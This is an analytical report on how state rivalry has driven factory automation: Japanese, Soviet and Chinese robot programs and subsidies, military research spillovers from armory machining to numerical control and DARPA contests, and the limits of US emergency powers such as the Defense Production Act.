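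The GAO, the US congressional auditor, also listed research funding and help for small firms to modernize their equipment among Japan's industrial policies. MITI's largest joint research project on robots, which began in 1983, aimed to develop machines for nuclear plants, the seabed and disaster sites, while carmakers mainly needed welding robots.

Commercial demand was much stronger. *Three‐year payback makes installing robots all worthwhile* (Hartley, 1981) described a small Japanese company that stopped buying components from subcontractors and made them itself with new equipment, including 11 robots. The company saved £1 million a year and expected to recover the cost within three years. Some of that saving came from dropping the subcontractors, so the robots alone may have taken longer to pay for themselves.

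By 1984 Japan had about half the world's industrial robots (Yonemoto, 1984, *History and future outlook for robots in Japan*). Early Japanese counts included simple machines that other countries didn't class as robots, so the true share was probably lower. Japan's robot stock reached roughly 270,000 in 1990 and peaked at about 410,000 in 1997.

Japanese factories seem to have used their machines well. *The Prospects for Modernizing Soviet Industry* (Popper 1990), a RAND Corporation study, contrasts Japan with the Soviet Union. Japanese firms usually improved their lines in small steps and spent three times as long as American firms on training workers to use new equipment. Two-thirds of Japan's computer-controlled machining centers were in small and medium-sized firms. Leasing and cheap loans were meant to reach these firms, so government help may have mattered more for them than for Toyota.

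### Soviet targets and Soviet factories

The Soviet state was running five-year robot programs in the 1970s. Their aims, according to Jurevich's *Industrial Robots in the USSR* (1979), were to spare people dangerous and boring work and make better use of labor. The program of Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was more clearly about rivalry. It was meant to bring Soviet industry up to world standards by 2000 and strengthen its base for competing with the West economically and militarily, according to the CIA's declassified research paper *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987). Investment in machine-building was due to rise by 80% through 1990, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy*.

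The program relied heavily on flexible manufacturing systems, which are groups of computer-controlled machine tools and robots that can switch between products. Popper thought these systems appealed partly because one line could, in theory, make both consumer goods and weapons, so civilian factories could have provided surge capacity for the armed forces.

Soviet factories made 14,000 robots in 1984, and planners wanted 120,000 in use in machine-building by 1990. But the CIA judged that most of the robots were closer to simple manipulators, which repeat a few preset motions, than to the programmable robots used in the West. Soviet officials claimed 60 flexible manufacturing systems in 1984, while in 1987 the CIA counted at least 35 full ones. The official number was higher because it included simpler groups of machines that lacked the computer support of Western systems. The plan for 1986–90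 called for 1,800 more systems, though probably by the looser definition.

Soviet claims about car plants were similarly vague. Another CIA study quotes a claim that at least 80% of manufacturing processes were "automated or mechanized" by 1983. A press that a worker loads by hand is mechanized, so the figure shows little about automation.

Soviet managers had good reasons to avoid new machines. Suppose a plant had to make 1,000 gearboxes a month, and installing robots would cut output to 800 for two months. The manager would miss the target twice and lose the bonus. If the robots later raised output to 1,100, the ministry would probably set next year's target at about that level. A private manufacturer would accept the two bad months because it could keep the extra profit. The Soviet state usually set staffing levels too, so a plant that needed fewer workers saved little.

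The same rewards discouraged Soviet managers from using flexible systems properly. These systems earn back their high cost by making many different parts in small batches, but managers made long runs of the same product to protect their targets.

Robot makers also had unit production targets, which favored simple designs. Buyers had to take the robots they were given, and makers felt no responsibility for them after they left the plant. The CIA found robot servicing very poorly developed as a result, so factories could expect little help when a robot broke.

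Popper expected the same machinery to be less productive in a Soviet plant than in a Western one. Soviet managers couldn't tell from their accounts how well they were using a machine, and they had no competitors to expose waste. Officials who saw poor results were likely to order more machines. Popper thought the new equipment might even cost the economy more than it returned.

The CIA and RAND, which did its study for the US Air Force, worked for the Soviet Union's rival, but Soviet specialists made some of the same criticisms. One official in charge of training wanted to limit flexible systems to small, well-prepared plants at first, and another critic thought them an expensive dead end. *The application of industrial robots in the Soviet engineering industry* found that Soviet conditions suited robots in many respects, but it also reported many problems in getting factories to adopt them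 and use them effectively. By 1989 the Soviet leadership had put consumer goods ahead of modernization.

Soviet factories could also have imported robots. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (6)* reported that the Soviet Union bought only 48 from Japan between 1977 and 1981, 30 of them to weld cars at one plant, although Western export controls didn't cover them. The low number fits an economy in which few managers wanted robots, but a shortage of foreign currency or a preference for Soviet suppliers might also explain it.

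### Made in China 2025 and its targets

China's government announced "Made in China 2025" in May 2015 to move the country from cheap mass production to advanced manufacturing. Robots and machine tools together made up one of its ten priority industries. *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019) quotes a 2016 plan in which the State Council blamed China's past defeats on missed industrial revolutions that had left it with "weak technology and a weak state". Fear of foreign powers was therefore part of the official case for technology in general, though officials also presented robots as an answer to a shrinking workforce.

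China's plan aimed for 150 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers by 2020. The official figure for that year was 246, but it was based on a narrow count of manufacturing workers that the International Federation of Robotics has since dropped. With the corrected count, density was about 78. Officials had also used the narrow count to set the target, so China beat it on that measure.

A second target was for Chinese firms to make 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020. Chinese factories installed about 168,000 robots that year and bought 30% of them, or about 50,000, from domestic makers. Exports would have added only a little. In 2024 Chinese factories bought about 168,000 robots from domestic makers, so China reached this target a few years late.

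### Who received the subsidies

In China, cities did most of the subsidizing, often under the slogan "replace humans with machines". Ma (2024), in *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?*, found 244 city policies that paid firms to buy or lease robots. The number of cities with such a policy rose from two in 2014 to 93 by 2023. The average subsidy was 17.5%, or about $7,000 on a typical $40,000 robot. About 43% of the policies subsidized only locally made robots, and another 28% paid more for local robots than for others.

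In Dongguan, a factory city in Guangdong province, 1,262 firms had applied to a scheme of this kind by the end of 2015. They invested more than 10 billion yuan and cut 71,000 jobs, or about 141,000 yuan per job, according to a *People's Daily* report that Cheng and colleagues cite. Chinese factory labor cost about $3.30 an hour in 2015, or roughly 50,000 yuan for a long working year, so the machines would have paid for themselves in about three years without a subsidy. If the city's figures are right, many of these firms would probably have bought the machines anyway, though perhaps later.

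Some totals were plainly exaggerated. Guangdong was widely reported to have created a $150 billion automation fund in 2015. That would buy 3.75 million robots at $40,000 each, nearly twice as many as all of China had in 2024. The figure probably included investment that the province hoped private firms would make.

Cheng and colleagues provide the best evidence on which firms bought robots. Their team visited 1,115 manufacturers in Guangdong and Hubei in 2016 and found that 8.6% had used robots the year before. They then compared firms of similar size and capital per worker within the same industry and province:

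- Firms with higher wages were more likely to have robots. An increase of one standard deviation went with a rise of 3 percentage points.
- Firms that lost more workers by choice were also more likely to have them, by a similar amount. Losing workers to layoffs made no difference.
- State-owned firms were, if anything, less likely to have robots, by about 4 points.
- Firms whose chief executive belonged to the Communist Party were 2 to 5 points more likely to have them, depending on what else the economists controlled for.

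The findings on wages and staff losses suggest ordinary commercial motives, while the finding on party members suggests some political influence. Only about 14 of the 96 robot users had received a robot subsidy, and few cities offered one at the time. The survey therefore shows that the boom began mostly without purchase subsidies, but not how much they mattered after 2016, when many more cities offered them.

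### What the subsidies added

Ma studied the later period by comparing each city that introduced a subsidy with a weighted mix of unsubsidized cities that had previously followed a similar path. After the subsidy, robot patent applications rose by 13.6% and the number of robot makers by 29.5%. The number of new manufacturing firms fell by 14%, while large manufacturers' revenue rose by 7.8%. Ma had no city-level figures on robot use, so the results are only indirect evidence of it. Some of the new robot makers might otherwise have opened elsewhere, since most of the subsidies favored local products.

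Ma then used an economic model of Chinese industry to estimate that a 20% subsidy raises demand for robots by 65%. If firms would have bought 100 robots without the subsidy, they buy 165 with it, and the state pays $8,000 toward each of the 165. The state therefore spends about $20,000 for each of the 65 additional robots, or half the price. It would spend much more per additional robot if firms responded less to the lower price, and the 65% comes from a model, not from observed purchases.

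In Ma's model, output rose by 1.2% as firms added robots, but total factor productivity fell by 2.4% because firms that could borrow cheaply bought too many robots while others still couldn't afford them. People in the model gain slightly from subsidies of up to 10% and lose from those above 20%. About 82% of the actual policies paid more than 10%.

The main study of Made in China 2025, Branstetter and Li's *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (2022), also found little gain. The government never published a list of the firms it supported, so Branstetter and Li searched company reports and found that 1,120 of 3,486 listed firms mentioned the plan. Manufacturers that mentioned it received more subsidies for innovation than those that didn't, but there was little statistical evidence that their productivity, patents or profits improved. The version published in 2024 found that they spent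 a larger share of sales on research but still found no clear gains in patents or productivity, according to SCCEI's *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*

This evidence is a limited test of robot policy. Robots were only one of ten priority industries, and the study followed firms for at most four years after they first mentioned the plan. The other firms received just as much in total subsidies, so the comparison shows the effect of being favored by this plan rather than of being subsidized. The study ends in 2018, partly because companies rarely mentioned the plan after that. Beijing had played it down once the trade war with the United States began.

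*Picking Winners?*, by Branstetter, Li and Ren, covers all subsidies to listed Chinese firms from 2007 to 2018. Firms' productivity tended to grow more slowly after they received subsidies, and subsidies for upgrading equipment did not improve productivity growth. Subsidies raised employment in the same year, whereas a drive to replace workers is meant to reduce it.

### Fraud, excess and the rise of Chinese robot makers

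To collect subsidies, firms can fake purchases or buy machines they don't need. In 2016 China's finance ministry found that five companies had cheated it of about 1 billion yuan in electric-vehicle subsidies. Robot subsidies created a similar incentive. But the distribution of robots across industries in Cheng and colleagues' survey closely matched the IFR's figures, with a correlation of 0.97. Widespread faking in particular industries would probably have lowered that correlation, although the national total could still be somewhat too high.

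Excess is easier to see among robot makers. China had 221 registered companies with "robotics" in their names in 2005 and 6,478 by the end of 2015. In 2016, subsidies made up 40% of the net profits of the four publicly listed robot makers. Many of the new companies were probably set up to collect subsidies, and an industry ministry official warned that year that the country was making too many low-end robots.

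Even so, some of these companies became serious competitors. Domestic makers supplied 30% of the industrial robots installed in China in 2020, according to the IFR. Their share rose to 47% in 2023 and 57% in 2024, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). In 2024 they supplied all the robots in textiles and 90% in metal and machinery, but only 31% in the car industry. Their total share slipped to 55% in 2025, according to Xinhua, because foreign makers' sales grew faster.

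Local subsidies probably helped Chinese robot makers, since many of the subsidies excluded or penalized outside suppliers. The makers' lower prices must have helped too. Made in China 2025 seems to have done more to shift the country's robot purchases toward Chinese makers than to make its factories more productive.

### Buyers, competitors and export markets

| | Japan, 1970s–1990s | Soviet Union, 1975–1990 | China, 2015–2025 |
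|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the robots | Mostly private firms | Ministries, through the plan | Mostly private firms |
| What a buyer gained | Lower costs | Little, and a risk to bonuses | Lower costs, plus a subsidy in many cities |
| Competition among robot makers | Strong | Almost none | Strong |
| Export pressure on buyers | Strong | Weak | Strong, especially in electronics |
| Use of the machines | Good | Often poor | Probably good for most |
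| Bought without the state | Most | Few | Most at first, less clear later |

Of the three drives, the Soviet one had the clearest military motive and the worst results. Ministries installed machines that managers had not asked for, so most of this automation would not have happened without the state, but much of it was badly used. Japanese firms used their robots well because they had chosen them, but this also meant the state added little to what firms would have done anyway. Any government that wants more automation than firms do is likely to face this tradeoff. Firms usually refuse a machine because it won't earn back its price in their factory, so the machines that only a state would pay for tend to be the least useful.

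Firms sometimes go without a useful machine because they can't borrow the money to buy it, and in those cases a state can add automation that works. Leasing suits these firms because a small workshop can get a robot even if no bank will lend to it. A uniform subsidy suits them less well, and in Ma's results it mainly helped large firms.

Competition alone does not make firms use machines well. Under heavy pressure from Japanese carmakers, General Motors spent $40 billion on new plants and programmable machines in the 1980s. One of its factories had 310 robots, yet Popper reports that it barely matched the quality and productivity of a plant with conventional equipment run on Toyota's methods. A comparison of 38 car plants in 13 countries found that management mattered far more than the number of robots.

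The case that export pressure mattered is weaker. Japanese carmakers had to satisfy foreign customers, and Soviet factories mostly did not. But within China, exporters were only about 2 percentage points more likely to use robots than similar firms that did not export, a difference that could be due to chance. American robot makers also sold in an open market, yet their shipments fell by a third between 1984 and 1989, according to the *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*.

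Three countries are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. The Soviet Union lacked competition, market prices and demanding export customers, so its failure could be due to any of them. Comparisons among Chinese firms and cities are more reliable because they share one political system, but these comparisons measure the effects of subsidies rather than of rivalry. All three drives also promoted machines that already had proven uses in other factories, so they are a better guide to subsidies for ordinary robots than to Beijing's 2026 campaign for humanoids, whose usefulness nobody has yet established.

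## When military research changed civilian factories

Besides promoting existing machines, states have paid for the invention of new ones, often through their armed forces. Some of these machines later spread to civilian factories. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit that goes to people who didn't pay for the work that produced it. If spillovers are large, rivalry between states could speed up automation even if no government subsidizes a civilian factory.

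Military money can reach civilian factories by four routes:

- **Knowledge.** Firms copy a machine or method that the armed forces paid someone to develop.
- **People.** Engineers and mechanics trained on military work take their skills to civilian employers.
- **A first buyer.** A military order covers the early years, when a machine costs too much for anyone else.
- **Standards.** Military rules about sizes, tolerances or data formats become the rules a whole industry uses.

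Defense research can also hold civilian firms back by crowding out their own research. Suppose a country has 10,000 engineers who can design machine tools, and weapons makers hire 2,000 of them. Training replacements takes years, and in the meantime civilian firms have 2,000 fewer engineers and pay more for the rest.

### Muskets with parts that fit

In 1800 a gunsmith filed the parts of each musket until they fitted together, so a spare part from one gun rarely fitted another. Armies wanted interchangeable parts so that soldiers could repair guns in the field. A French general, Jean-Baptiste de Gribeauval, promoted the idea in the 1760s, and French workers came close to making such parts with hand tools. Official support faded after the French Revolution, but the idea had reached the US War Department through French officers and Thomas Jefferson, who had visited a French gun workshop.

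In 1813 the War Department ordered 20,000 pistols from Simeon North of Connecticut and required any part to fit any of them. Invention & Technology's *Robbins & Lawrence And The American System* (1991) calls North's contract the first of its kind, though popular history credits Eli Whitney with interchangeable parts. According to *Money, the market, and the military origins of the American System* (Trebat, 2025), North developed a milling machine to fulfil the contract. A milling machine feeds metal into a rotating cutter with many teeth, replacing much of the filing.

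Thomas Blanchard's lathe mechanized the carving of wooden gunstocks, whose irregular shape had required a master craftsman. One wheel rolled over a finished stock while a linked cutting wheel carved the same shape into a new block. A worker only had to load and unload the machine. From 1823 Blanchard ran a workshop inside the federal armory at Springfield, Massachusetts, and designed 14 machines that divided the job into steps.

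Eaton (2026), in *Blanchard's Lathe and the Long Arc of American Manufacturing*, reports that eight years after introducing the lathe, the armory made 55% more stocks a month. But tooling costs raised the price it paid for each stock, and the lathe took thirty years and a redesign to save money. A private gunmaker would probably have given up. The War Department carried on because it wanted uniform guns more than cheap ones. The historian David Hounshell, whom Trebat cites, thinks the department would have accepted hand labor if that had produced uniform guns.

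The investment also allowed Springfield to raise production quickly in wartime. In 1864, during the Civil War, it made 276,000 muskets, about twenty times its average yearly output in the 1850s. More workers and more machines contributed to the increase.

### How armory methods reached private makers

The War Department deliberately spread the new methods. Its contractors had to let the federal armories use their inventions without royalties, and officials encouraged manufacturers of any kind to come and draw the armories' machines. According to *The Springfield Armory's role in developing interchangeable parts*, the superintendent, Roswell Lee, also shared equipment and hired people to promote the exchange of ideas. The War Department also funded the other federal armory, at Harpers Ferry in Virginia, but Smith (1980), in *Harpers Ferry Armory and New Technology*, describes how local politics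 and social conditions there affected the way managers handled mechanization.

Skilled workers spread the methods furthest. Henry Leland built tools at the Springfield Armory, then worked at Samuel Colt's gun factory and the toolmaker Brown & Sharpe, where he invented a grinding machine. He founded the Cadillac car company in 1902. Firms that made tools for the armories later sold tools to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and typewriters.

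Large military orders gave gunmakers a reason to buy machines. Financial History (2023) reports that the War Department ordered more than 37,000 copies of one breech-loading rifle over a quarter of a century. Of the six largest private gun factories that Trebat could identify in 1840, four had federal contracts, and the other two went bankrupt in 1842. British gunmakers, who got small and irregular orders, kept working by hand. In 1854 a parliamentary committee asked one of them whether he would use machinery to make 500,000 guns a year, and he replied, "I could not make them without."

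Civilian manufacturers followed slowly. Two of the three big sewing-machine firms had close ties to the arms industry and adopted its methods when they started in the 1850s. The third, Singer, still lacked interchangeable parts in the early 1880s. Its managers began to pursue them when sales grew and distant customers needed spare parts that fitted. The army had first wanted interchangeable parts for much the same reason.

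Many economic historians credit the market instead. They argue that plentiful land and raw materials kept American wages high, which gave firms a reason to replace skilled workers with machines. Trebat answers that high wages should then have produced these methods in many industries at once, but nearly all the basic machines came from gunmaking between 1810 and 1840. British manufacturers also had more machinery per worker than American ones in 1860.

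Trebat's case is strong for precise metal parts and weaker for mass production in general. Eli Terry of Connecticut was making wooden clocks by the thousand before 1810 with no military buyer, although wooden clock parts can fit together more loosely than the parts of a gun lock. The War Department probably brought precise metalworking forward by some decades, but Americans would probably have developed it eventually for sewing machines and bicycles.

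### Machine tools that read instructions

Blanchard's lathe could only copy a physical model. After the Second World War, the US Air Force wanted machines that could cut the curved parts of fast aircraft from solid metal and switch between parts without a new model. In 1949 it gave a contract to John Parsons, a Michigan maker of helicopter blades, who had the idea of guiding a milling machine with punched cards. Parsons brought in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that had developed controls for aiming guns during the war. The laboratory demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

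Engineers called the method numerical control. It works in four steps:

1. A programmer turns the drawing of a part into a list of positions for the cutting tool, allowing for the tool's width.
2. The programmer, or a computer, breaks each curve into short straight lines. A circle of 50 mm radius, accurate to a hundredth of a millimeter, takes about 160 of them.
3. A punched tape carries the list to the machine. Later machines store it electronically.
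4. Motors move the tool or the metal to each position in turn, while sensors report where it really is and the controller corrects any error.

Cutting a curved wing panel required thousands of programmed tool positions, which in the 1950s meant a large computer and specialist programmers. MIT's engineers had expected programming to be trivial because they didn't realize how much machinists knew about cutting metal, according to notes on Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*. The military spent $62 million on development alone. Few firms would buy the numerically controlled machine tools, so in the mid-1950s the Air Force bought more than 100 and put them in its contractors' factories.

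Small firms adopted numerical control slowly because the machines cost too much and programming took too long. Suppose a machinist needs an hour to make a part by hand. A numerically controlled machine takes 36 minutes, but someone must first spend 20 hours writing the program. The machine saves time only after 50 parts, and a small shop may never get an order that large. If better software cuts programming to two hours, the machine saves time after only five parts. Cheap microprocessors made this kind of improvement possible from the 1970s, about twenty years after the Air Force's purchases.

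### Noble's argument about control

The historian David Noble argued that numerical control beat competing methods for reasons other than quality or cost. With one competitor, record-playback, which General Electric developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. Skilled workers would still have decided how to cut the metal. Numerical control moved that decision to programmers in an office, which Noble thought appealed to managers who wanted more power over their workers and to a military used to giving orders. The Air Force could impose its choice because it was paying.

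Record-playback, however, could reproduce only what a machinist could do, including the mistakes, and the Air Force wanted shapes that were defined by equations and very hard to cut by hand. Changing the design also meant making the first part again. So the military's needs can explain much of the choice without assuming any wish to control workers.

B. Kuttner, who ran a company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, raised a different objection in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. Kuttner wrote that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, which make parts to order and mostly have fewer than fifty employees. These shops used the machines for batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, too many to make by hand and too few to justify a special-purpose machine. In Kuttner's experience, the change to numerical control worked only under an experienced machinist, who now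 planned the cutting as well as doing it. Kuttner conceded that aerospace firms did separate programming from cutting. The letter was a response to a review and an earlier article of Noble's, not to the book.

James Fallows, who had written the review, doubted the 90% figure. In a 1983 survey, plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of numerically controlled equipment but also 60% of all machine tools, so by then smaller plants had a proportionate share of the new machines. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that numerical control suited only big firms with large offices. It fits better with the idea that the military designed the machines for its own purposes and others adapted them once they became cheap.

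Noble seems right that the Air Force created the early market and influenced the design. While American toolmakers served aerospace customers with complex machines, Japanese makers developed simpler ones that small shops could afford, and by 1986 imports supplied close to half of the machine tools Americans bought. President Reagan then negotiated limits on machine-tool imports from Japan and Taiwan, citing national security. A research program meant to strengthen the defense industry may have helped make it dependent on foreign machines, although a strong dollar and poor management also hurt American toolmakers.

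The idea behind record-playback has since come back in China's robot training centers, where humanoids learn from recorded human movements.

### How much private research follows

Historians rarely write about projects that led nowhere, so a few famous machines can't show whether defense research usually helps civilian firms. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) estimates the average effect from data on industries across the rich countries of the OECD and on individual French firms.

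Governments often fund research in industries that are already growing, which would make the funding look more useful than it is. To get around this, the economists predicted each industry's defense research:

predicted defense research = the industry's usual share × the country's total defense research

If aerospace usually receives 40% of the total and the total rises by $1 billion, the formula predicts $400 million more for aerospace, regardless of the industry's own prospects. If private research rises with the prediction, the government's money is therefore more likely to be the cause.

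Moretti and colleagues found that government-funded research increased private research spending rather than displacing it. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, firms there raised their own research spending by about 5%. Some of the extra money went to higher pay, but the firms also hired more researchers. Productivity also grew somewhat faster.

If a 10% increase in government research spending raises firms' spending by 5%, the gain per government dollar depends on how much each was already spending. In an industry where the government spends $100 million and firms spend $400 million, another $10 million from the government brings in $20 million from firms. Where the government spends $400 million and firms spend $100 million, another $40 million brings in only $5 million. Weapons makers are usually closer to the second case, and makers of factory machinery to the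 first.

Defense research rises when a country feels threatened, and aerospace firms may then do more research of their own because they expect weapons orders. The method can't separate this from the effect of government funding. It also makes comparisons only within industries, so it could miss engineers who left a carmaker to join an aircraft firm.

Private research in an industry also rose when other countries' governments funded research in it. Spillover is therefore a poor way to gain an advantage over a rival, which may benefit too. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, helped pay for MIT's Cheetah, a running robot with strong, lightly geared motors. MIT researchers later published a smaller design, and Chinese suppliers now sell cheap copies of its motors.

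### What wartime research left behind

The largest burst of military research came in the Second World War, when the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,000 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $500 million. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) traced the resulting inventions and compared places and technologies that received a lot of this money with those that received little.

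Places with more inventions funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) became technology centers, with more patents, new high-tech firms and high-tech jobs. The gap lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat think it lasted because inventors and firms attracted others to the same place. OSRD had chosen contractors who were already good at research, so the comparison is imperfect, but a head start alone would not explain why the gap kept growing after the funding stopped.

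Research contracts therefore had a more lasting effect than the production drive of the same years. Most of what workers learned about building bombers and ships lost its value in 1945, but knowledge of radar and electronics had many peacetime uses. OSRD worked on weapons and medicine, not factory machines, so it affected automation indirectly, through electronics and computers. Gross and Sampat also warn in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* against assuming that the wartime approach would work elsewhere. By 1940 the federal government had funded little research, so there was a great deal left to discover and much less private research to displace.

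### Contests for vehicles and robots

DARPA has tried offering prizes as a cheaper way to start an industry. In 2004 it offered $1 million in a race for driverless vehicles along a 142-mile desert route. The best one went less than eight miles. A year later five vehicles completed a similar course, and in 2007 six finished a course through mock city streets.

The contests did more for civilian transport than for the Army. Google hired leading members of the winning teams when it began its driverless car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, now sells rides in several American cities. Congress had wanted a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015, but the Army fell far short. The prizes were tiny compared with the billions that private investors later spent, but those investors learned from the contests that the problem could be solved and whom to hire.

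DARPA's Robotics Challenge, which ended in 2015, has had less effect so far. Its robots had to drive a car, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall and climb stairs. DARPA got the idea from the Fukushima nuclear accident, where people could not safely enter the plant, so rivalry was not the main motive. Three of the 23 finalists completed every task, and many robots fell over. A South Korean team won with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels. DARPA also paid the American firm Boston Dynamics to build the Atlas humanoid for several teams. Hyundai, the South Korean carmaker, now controls that firm and plans to use a later version of Atlas in its car factories.

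No large buyer was waiting for humanoids as Google was for driverless cars, and the Pentagon didn't order thousands of them. The War Department, by contrast, kept buying guns for decades while its contractors improved their machines. China's campaign to open state-owned workplaces to humanoids is closer to the War Department's approach than DARPA's contest was.

### From civilian factories to the military

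Much of the technology that armies now want was developed for consumers. In the early 1980s, General Motors and the Japanese firm Sumitomo developed the strong magnets now used in small drones' motors. Sony first sold lithium-ion batteries for video cameras, and smartphones made motion sensors cheap. The main exception is satellite navigation, which the American military built for itself.

The federal government's share of American research and development spending has also fallen, from about two-thirds in the mid-1960s, when the money went largely to defense and space, to about a fifth today.

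Chinese humanoids draw on electric cars in the same way. The carmaker XPeng uses its own car chips in its humanoid, and the car-parts suppliers Tuopu and Sanhua have moved into robot joints. Laser sensors that Hesai and RoboSense developed for cars now guide robots as well. Such parts cost less because cars use so many of them. China built more than 12 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles in 2024. If each had thirty small motors, a modest number for a modern car, they needed over 360 million motors. The 100,000 humanoids that China expects to make in 2026 would need about 3 million, at thirty joints each. Car and humanoid motors differ, but they share magnets, winding machines and control electronics.

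Military demand can still matter where it is large. Ukraine's 10 million drones a year need about 40 million motors if most have four rotors, which is enough to keep automated winding machines busy. Ukrainian firms have begun making their own motors, and their production lines could later make motors for power tools or robots, though they would be catching up with civilian technology rather than creating it.

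If technology now flows mainly from civilian to military use, rivalry is less likely to give factories new kinds of machine. It could still lead governments to support civilian motor and battery factories, so that a rival can't cut off the parts for their drones. China backed electric cars partly for a similar reason, since it wanted to import less oil as well as clean its air and build an industry. Cheap robot parts were a side effect, and nobody can say how much of that industry would exist without state support.

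Rivalry can also keep military research from spreading to civilian factories. Springfield's superintendent let private firms copy the armory's machines because almost all the firms were American and many made guns for the government. Today, a factory in Shenzhen can get a published design as quickly as one in Ohio. A government that fears a rival has more reason to pay for research but also more reason to keep it secret, and secrecy prevents American factories from copying the machines.

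## Emergency powers against labor and regulatory limits

Even after a government pays for a machine, a union contract can forbid its use, or a city can refuse to permit the building the machine needs. An intense rivalry might lead governments to use emergency powers to override such limits. In the United States, the president's emergency powers cover goods and money far more than they cover labor.

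### Which limits an emergency can override

No U.S. federal law stops a private firm from replacing its workers with machines, and a factory doesn't need official approval to install a robot, but more specific limits apply.

| Limit | How it slows automation | What a US emergency power can do |
|---|---|---|
| Union contract | May ban a machine or guarantee jobs until the contract expires | Leaves the contract alone, but a court can delay a strike for 80 days |
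| Staffing rule | Sets a minimum crew, such as two people on most trains | The agency that wrote the rule can sometimes waive it |
| Safety rule | Requires guards and shutdown procedures around machines | The labor secretary can exempt employers for national defense, but workers must get notice and a hearing if this lasts over six months |
| Planning and environmental permission | Delays new buildings | Federal agencies can hurry their own reviews, but states and cities issue most factory permits |
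| Layoff law | Requires 60 days' notice of most large layoffs | Very little, and the law doesn't forbid layoffs anyway |

The government has more power over its own staff. In March 2025 President Trump cited national security to end collective bargaining at the Defense Department and many other agencies. That power doesn't apply to the private firms that make most American weapons.

### Priority orders and public money

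The main emergency law for industry is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. The original Act let the president seize property, control wages and force the settlement of some labor disputes. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953 (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*), but kept the president's powers to put defense orders first and pay for new capacity.

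A priority order works in four steps:

1. A federal agency puts a rating on its order.
2. The supplier has to accept the order if it is able to fill it.
3. The supplier gives its own suppliers the same rating for the parts it needs.
4. Customers without a rating wait, and the Act protects the supplier if they sue over the delay.

The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year, most of them routine. Suppose a shell plant and a carmaker each order 50 robots from a maker that can build only 50 in the next six months. Under Commerce Department rules, a contractor needs specific permission to use a rating for production equipment. If the shell plant has that permission, it gets its robots first and the carmaker waits until the following year. The rating moves automation from a civilian factory to a military one, and total automation rises only if the maker expands.

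Because the Act covers services, officials could also tell a firm that installs robots to serve the shell plant first. They couldn't make an engineer take or keep a job there, because the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president give priority only to contracts "other than contracts of employment". Congress included that exception in the original *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950).

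The financing power comes closer to letting the government automate a factory. The president has to find that a product is essential to national defense and that industry won't supply it in time without help. The government can then lend money, guarantee loans or promise to buy the output. It can also install government-owned equipment in private factories and pay to improve their production processes, according to a copy of the statute published by CustomsMobile. A foundry could therefore get robots at public expense, but the owner would have to agree because the power to seize property has lapsed. Nothing in the Act lets an official order the owner to use the robots or dismiss anyone.

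Under the Defense Production Act, purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortage need an act of Congress, although the president can waive some of the conditions in a declared emergency, as Trump did during the covid pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic.

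Most of the recent Defense Production Act money has gone to energy. Republicans set aside $1 billion in July 2025, and officials have since announced up to $425 million for coal plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for power lines and $42 million for a gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). That is nearly three-fifths of the total, and none of it pays for factory machinery. The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $5.6 billion for missile and munitions production. Some of that would probably buy automated production lines if Congress approved it.

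In June 2026 Trump invoked the Act again, after the war with Iran had run down American weapon stocks. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The Act requires this finding before officials can help competing firms plan production jointly, with protection from antitrust law. This may speed up output, but it relies on voluntary agreements.

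### A law about to expire

Most of the Act will expire on 11 December 2026 under a stopgap budget unless the U.S. Congress extends it again. It lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Lawmakers had not settled the next budget as of 25 November, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported.

The same stopgap hinders a munitions build-up. Until it ends, the Pentagon can't start new production or raise production rates above 2026 levels, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The White House has asked for exceptions.

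A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 and let officials make larger purchases without a separate act of Congress. The bill would also limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Rivalry with China has therefore produced support for more spending, along with some wariness of giving presidents more power to command companies. *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Schadlow 2025) finds that spending under the Act has filled gaps in particular emergencies but had "mixed results" in strengthening the defense industry for the long term.

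### Faster permits and delayed strikes

Emergency orders on permits mostly speed up federal reviews. Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025, and the Interior Department then cut some environmental reviews to 14 days and the most detailed ones to about 28. These rules cover energy projects that the department has a role in approving, whereas an ordinary factory on private land needs permits mainly from its state and city. Funding doesn't remove a state's objections either. A pipeline that received $42 million is meant to carry gas to New York, where officials have opposed it for years.

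Ordinary legislation has done more for factories than emergency powers have. In October 2024 Congress exempted many subsidized chip plants from federal environmental review, largely because lawmakers feared dependence on Asian suppliers. Rivalry did lead Congress to lift a regulatory limit in this case, but only for one industry, and the exemption left state permits in place.

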